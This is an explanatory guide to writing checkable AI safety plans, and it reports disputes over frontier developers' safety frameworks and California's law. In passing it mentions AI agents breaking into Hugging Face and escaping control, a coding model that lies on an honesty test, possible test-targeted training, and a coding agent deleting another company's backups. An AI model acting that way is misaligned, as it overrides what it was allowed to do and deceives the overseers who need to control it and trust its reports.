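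### Why "as appropriate" matters

Suppose a developer promises to "notify the authorities as appropriate", then learns that someone used its model to attack a hospital's computers and tells nobody. To show that the developer broke its promise, a critic would have to prove that notification was appropriate, which the developer had reserved the right to decide. The wording also makes it harder for an employee who wants to notify the authorities to persuade a reluctant manager, because they can't show that the plan requires it.

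Stelling and colleagues found that two companies had loosened the wording of their plans. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain circumstances. By August it said only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind changed its statement that safety cases "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary", and removed the figure "2x" from its description of a model that substantially accelerates AI research. The companies' conduct may not have changed, but outsiders now have one less way to check it.

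The word "may" is a problem when it describes something the organisation ought to do, but not when it gives somebody a power. "Any clerk may switch the tool off" is a strong rule, and anyone can check whether a manager has ever prevented a clerk from doing so.

A comparison with competitors can make a plan as hard to check as the phrase "as appropriate" does. Meta's 2025 framework set a threshold at which a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. To check whether a model has reached it, an outsider would need to know what every other available model can do.

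### The case for discretion

Companies have good reasons not to fix everything in advance. Researchers are still working out which tests predict danger, and a safeguard that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's. A precise rule can also give a company a reason to fudge the measurement. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic also came to think that specifying safeguards for distant capability levels was "overly rigid".

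Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. This seems right, since people may rely on a firm promise and take fewer precautions of their own. But they also point out that Anthropic's new system still depends largely on the company's own reports. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Stelling and colleagues argue that how flexible a framework should be depends on its purpose. Flexible wording may suit a framework that helps a company learn, but it is a problem in one that outsiders use to hold the company to account. Californian and European rules now use frameworks for accountability, and a company can't easily write one document that serves both purposes.

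Immature science is a good reason to leave the choice of test open. It doesn't explain why a company can't name the person who decides, set a deadline or record the reason. A reasonable compromise is a firm rule with a visible exception:

> We run these tests every three months. The chief scientist may replace a test with a better one, but must publish the reason and both sets of results within 30 days.

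This lets the company learn while showing outsiders what it changed. The company still has an incentive to fudge results, so an outsider should run, or at least check, the tests for the most important thresholds.

### Three clauses rewritten

The vague clauses below are invented, but many plans contain something similar.

| Vague clause | Checkable clause |
|---|---|
| A frontier developer: "We may involve external experts in testing our safeguards where appropriate." | "Before we release a model at tier 2 or above, an outside team spends at least ten working days trying to get round its safeguards. We publish the team's own summary and remove only details that would help an attacker. If we release a model without this test, the chief executive publishes the reason the same day." |
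| A hospital: "Staff will monitor the scan-reading tool regularly and take action as necessary." | "Every Monday, a radiologist rereads 50 random scans that the tool marked as clear the week before, and records the results. If the tool missed a fracture in two or more, the department stops using it that day." |
| A bus company: "We will escalate serious concerns in a timely manner." | "Anyone who thinks the email tool could hurt someone phones the duty controller, who switches it off within 15 minutes and tells the operations director the same day. The controller writes down the time of the call and the time the tool went off." |

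Each new clause specifies who must do what and when, and leaves a record that an outsider could ask to see. The new clauses are much longer, so a team should write only its most important promises this way.

A clause can be easy to check and still be inadequate. If the hospital's tool misses a fracture in 2 percent of the scans it marks as clear, the Monday check has only about a one in four chance of stopping the tool in any given week. An auditor could confirm that the radiologist followed the plan even though patients went home with undiagnosed wrist fractures. The hospital could reread more scans, or stop the tool after a single missed fracture and accept more false alarms.

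### Signs of a plan written for show

Some plans exist mainly so that somebody can say there is one. A reviewer can often recognise them from the text:

- The plan would suit another organisation if you changed the name at the top.
- Every failure belongs to the model or the supplier, and none to the staff.
- Every residual risk is "low", including those with no mitigation.
- The system passed every test the first time. The bank's plan, by contrast, records two failed first runs.
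- The test results are for an older version than the one in use.
- There are numbers, but nothing happens when the system exceeds them.
- Nobody has estimated how many hours the checks will take.
- The plan has three pages of principles and no telephone number for the weekend.

One of these signs alone proves little, since a simple tool may well pass its tests the first time. If a plan shows several of them, the reviewer should call someone it names and ask what they would do if the system failed tonight. That person may not know the plan names them if it was written for show.

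## Keeping to the plan and revising it

People rarely object to a safety plan until following it would delay something they want. At the bus company this happens in June, when the email tool makes five false refund promises in testing and the limit is two. Frontier developers have publicly faced the same choice between following their plans and avoiding delay. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI, xAI and Google of releasing models without doing what their own frameworks required. In another case, OpenAI held back work on its most capable model because of a written threshold.

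### An "ambiguous" clause at OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classed as High in hacking ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when it deploys such a model widely inside the company. These safeguards are meant to prevent harmful actions by the model itself, such as disabling a monitor or sabotaging research, rather than misuse by customers.

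The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. In the model's safety report, OpenAI called the clause's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as "confident" that OpenAI had complied. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

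Anyone can check the clause in the framework. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that explains the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards without that condition, so the requirement as written has no exception, though OpenAI may be right about what its drafters meant.

OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also thin. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It had classed the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule that level out, but for autonomy it treated a lack of proof as a reason to go ahead. Elsewhere in the safety report, it described the hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards. The critics' reading of the text is more convincing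 than OpenAI's, although nobody has shown that the missing safeguards led to any harm.

### New models without risk tiers

The second dispute concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets three risk tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. In it, OpenAI says it uses these tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of the California law in 2026.

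OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had published assessments of these models under its Preparedness Framework.

This is a reasonable answer for hacking, because the two frameworks describe the highest level in almost the same words. A reader can work out that Astra, which OpenAI classed as Critical, belongs in tier 3, but can't make the same comparison for loss of control. The nearest category in the Preparedness Framework covers only AI that improves itself, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra in the same summer that its agents broke into Hugging Face.

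Whether OpenAI broke a promise is less clear here than in the Codex case. It promised to publish details, not necessarily tiers, and the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" lets it argue that a tier wasn't practicable. It may also have assigned tiers privately. OpenAI could have settled the matter with one line in each model's safety report.

### xAI's honesty limit and Google's update

In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. Gallagher describes this case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings.

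xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do. There may be a good case for a different limit for coding models, but xAI should have made it in the framework, before the release. California's law was not yet in force, so xAI at most broke a voluntary promise.

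A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time on the test. An outsider can't tell whether this reflects real progress or training aimed at the test. Either way, the model is hardly safer than one that lies 51 percent of the time.

Google's dispute began on 12 February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to running new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

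The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also carried out further safety evaluations and confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update. If so, users had access to the new model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

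That inference is plausible but unconfirmed. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise, since the words Gallagher quotes are about testing, not publication. But the first answer implied that no new tests were needed, while the second implied that Google had run some, and nobody outside the company could check either answer.

### What regulators have done

No regulator or court had publicly ruled on any of these four accusations by early December 2026. In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the Codex release.

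California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The state says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

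The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for court orders to stop the practices. These could cost OpenAI much more.

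Unfair competition law covers ordinary businesses as well as AI developers. If the bus company tells customers on its website that a member of staff checks every reply, it should make sure that someone does.

### The threshold that slowed Astra

If a model reaches the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

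On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened its security controls and paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

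The restrictions delayed OpenAI's work and used computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run had not started. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards.

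This is the best available evidence that a written threshold can change what a frontier developer does. But OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in was another reason for the two-week pause. The threshold itself only led OpenAI to stop Astra work that fell short of the new controls, and to require monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. These details come from OpenAI, and no outsider has confirmed how much work stopped.

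OpenAI's response was milder than the rule suggests, because it let some Astra training continue if the work met the new controls. The company could argue that it had now specified those controls, so the condition for a complete halt no longer applied. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, 16 days before it released Astra, it was still planning that update.

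Even so, the rule had two features that the disputed ones lacked. First, it tied a specific level to a specific action, and OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough to trigger it, so nobody had to prove beforehand that Astra was dangerous. Second, OpenAI could proceed with the model by improving its safeguards, and a company is more likely to obey a burdensome rule if it can see how the burden will end. Only 27 days passed between the announcement and the release.

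### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had similarly promised in 2023 to put matching safeguards in place or pause if one of its models reached a dangerous capability. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

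Critics had expected this. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher, who quotes both sides, concludes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong.

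Anthropic could have relieved the pressure Karnofsky describes by having outsiders judge the results. This would not have answered Kaplan's objection, because an honest outsider might have stopped Anthropic while its rivals carried on.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with rivals in a different way. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it:

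- judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

A company with this kind of clause can keep its original promise in the text and must announce any departure from it. But one reckless company can still gradually lower the standard for the others.

Anthropic has kept revising its policy. METR lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April and 3.3 in May, and version 3.4 was out by July. By contrast, the first major revision took 13 months. Frequent updates let a company correct mistakes quickly, but they make it hard for outsiders to keep up.

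### One plan for the law and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one framework for legal compliance and a separate voluntary one. Anthropic published its compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them.

OpenAI's pair is easier to compare because both documents cover hacking in detail:

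| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No general category | Three tiers, mostly provisional |
| Hacking, second-highest level | Safeguards against misuse before release, and against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Tier 2, with "appropriate" mitigations |
| Hacking, highest level | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3, with "appropriate" mitigations |

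The legal document covers more kinds of risk, and it covers smaller disasters because its threshold for severe harm is lower. But it commits OpenAI to less when a model reaches a given level. Only the voluntary document contains the rule that delayed Astra and the clause at the centre of the Codex dispute. If a similar dispute arose now, OpenAI could argue that the clause was never part of the framework it must follow under Californian law.

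A company has good reasons to keep the safety plan it writes for regulators separate from its own. The laws use their own definitions and computing thresholds, and a regulator needs a document organised around them. A company may also want to try out a demanding rule before it knows whether the rule works, and it would be foolish to do that in a plan where every mistake is a legal violation.

The less admirable reason is that penalties for breaking your own plan make each precise promise a liability. Suppose a developer makes ten precise promises and has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each one in a given year. It then has about a 40 percent chance of breaking at least one. At $1 million per violation, its expected fines are $500,000 a year. A rival that behaves the same way but promises only "appropriate" measures would probably pay nothing.

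A fine of half a million dollars is trivial for a company like OpenAI, which Gallagher says is worth $730 billion, so it does little to stop such a company from breaking a promise it finds inconvenient. But even a small fine can persuade the company's lawyers to leave the promise out of the plan, because leaving it out costs the company nothing.

Outside audits don't remove this incentive. An auditor who checks whether a company followed a vague plan will usually find that it did. Gallagher therefore wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, as in American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. But a board for AI would have to draw many of its members from the industry it was regulating.

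The same problem can arise in an ordinary contract. If the county makes the bus company's safety plan part of their agreement, the office manager may replace "50 emails every Friday" with "regular sampling". The county could discourage vague wording by treating honest lapses leniently. For example, the company would sample 100 emails the next week if it missed a Friday and reported it, and would pay a fine only if it hid the lapse.

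### Rules for changing a plan

The bus company needs rules for changing its plan, and should agree on them before anyone wants a particular change. It could write:

> Each version of this plan has a number and a date, and we keep the old ones. The office manager may make the plan stricter at any time. Only the operations director may loosen it, and only after reading the payments desk's written opinion. A looser rule applies only to tests that have not started. If a clause is unclear, we follow the stricter reading until someone amends it. The director may grant a written exception, with a reason, for up to 30 days. After two exceptions to the same rule, we either change the rule or go back to following it.

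This is stricter than the company's first release conditions, which let the director change a pass mark after seeing the results. Suppose the director still wants to launch in June despite the five false promises. Under the new rules, the director would have to sign an exception, perhaps one requiring the payments desk to check every refund until mid-July. The record would show that the tool failed and who decided to use it anyway. If the director could instead raise the limit to five, someone reading the plan a year later would see only that the tool had passed.

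The rule about unclear clauses is for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. People tend to discover that a clause is ambiguous when it blocks something they want to do, so whoever wants to launch shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt. They can still ask for an amendment or an exception.

The operations director also wants shorter waits for customers, so is not fully independent. The payments desk, which has to deal with false promises, therefore gives its opinion first. Large companies can involve their boards. OpenAI presents material changes to its legal framework to a board committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval.

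An ordinary company can record its reasons for each change in a table at the back of the plan:

| Version | Date (2027) | Change | Reason | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 April | First version | New tool | Operations director |
| 1.1 | 14 June | The tool will launch without refund replies | Five false promises in 200 test emails | Office manager |
| 1.2 | 19 July | The tool may draft refund replies | One false promise in 200 new test emails | Operations director, after a second opinion from the payments desk |
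| 1.3 | 10 September | Clerks sample timetable replies three times a week instead of once | 23 customers got wrong advice about the airport coach | Office manager |
| 1.4 | 22 November | The Friday sample falls from 50 emails to 30 | No serious errors since September | Operations director; the payments desk objected because fares change in January |

The last entry is the most useful to a later reader. If the tool starts quoting old fares in January, the company will know someone warned about it and can restore the larger sample the same day.

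The company should review the plan after every incident, including incidents at other companies. OpenAI lists incidents affecting the industry among the factors in its reviews. After reading that a coding agent has deleted another company's backups, the web manager can check in ten minutes whether the agent on the season-ticket site could do the same.

Finally, someone from outside the team should check whether people are following the plan. Suppose the clerks skipped the Friday sample in 10 of the past 52 weeks. A checker who asks for the records of five weeks chosen at random has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Asking for ten weeks raises this to 91 percent. The checker should choose the weeks and give no advance notice, or the clerks may fill in the gaps the night before.

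If records are missing, the checker needs to find out why before recommending a fix. Clerks who skipped the sample in every school holiday were probably short-staffed, and the company could train someone from another office to help. If they skipped it because it never found anything, a smaller sample might be enough. The checker should report the missing weeks to the operations director as well as the office manager, because the office manager may have told the clerks to skip the sample.
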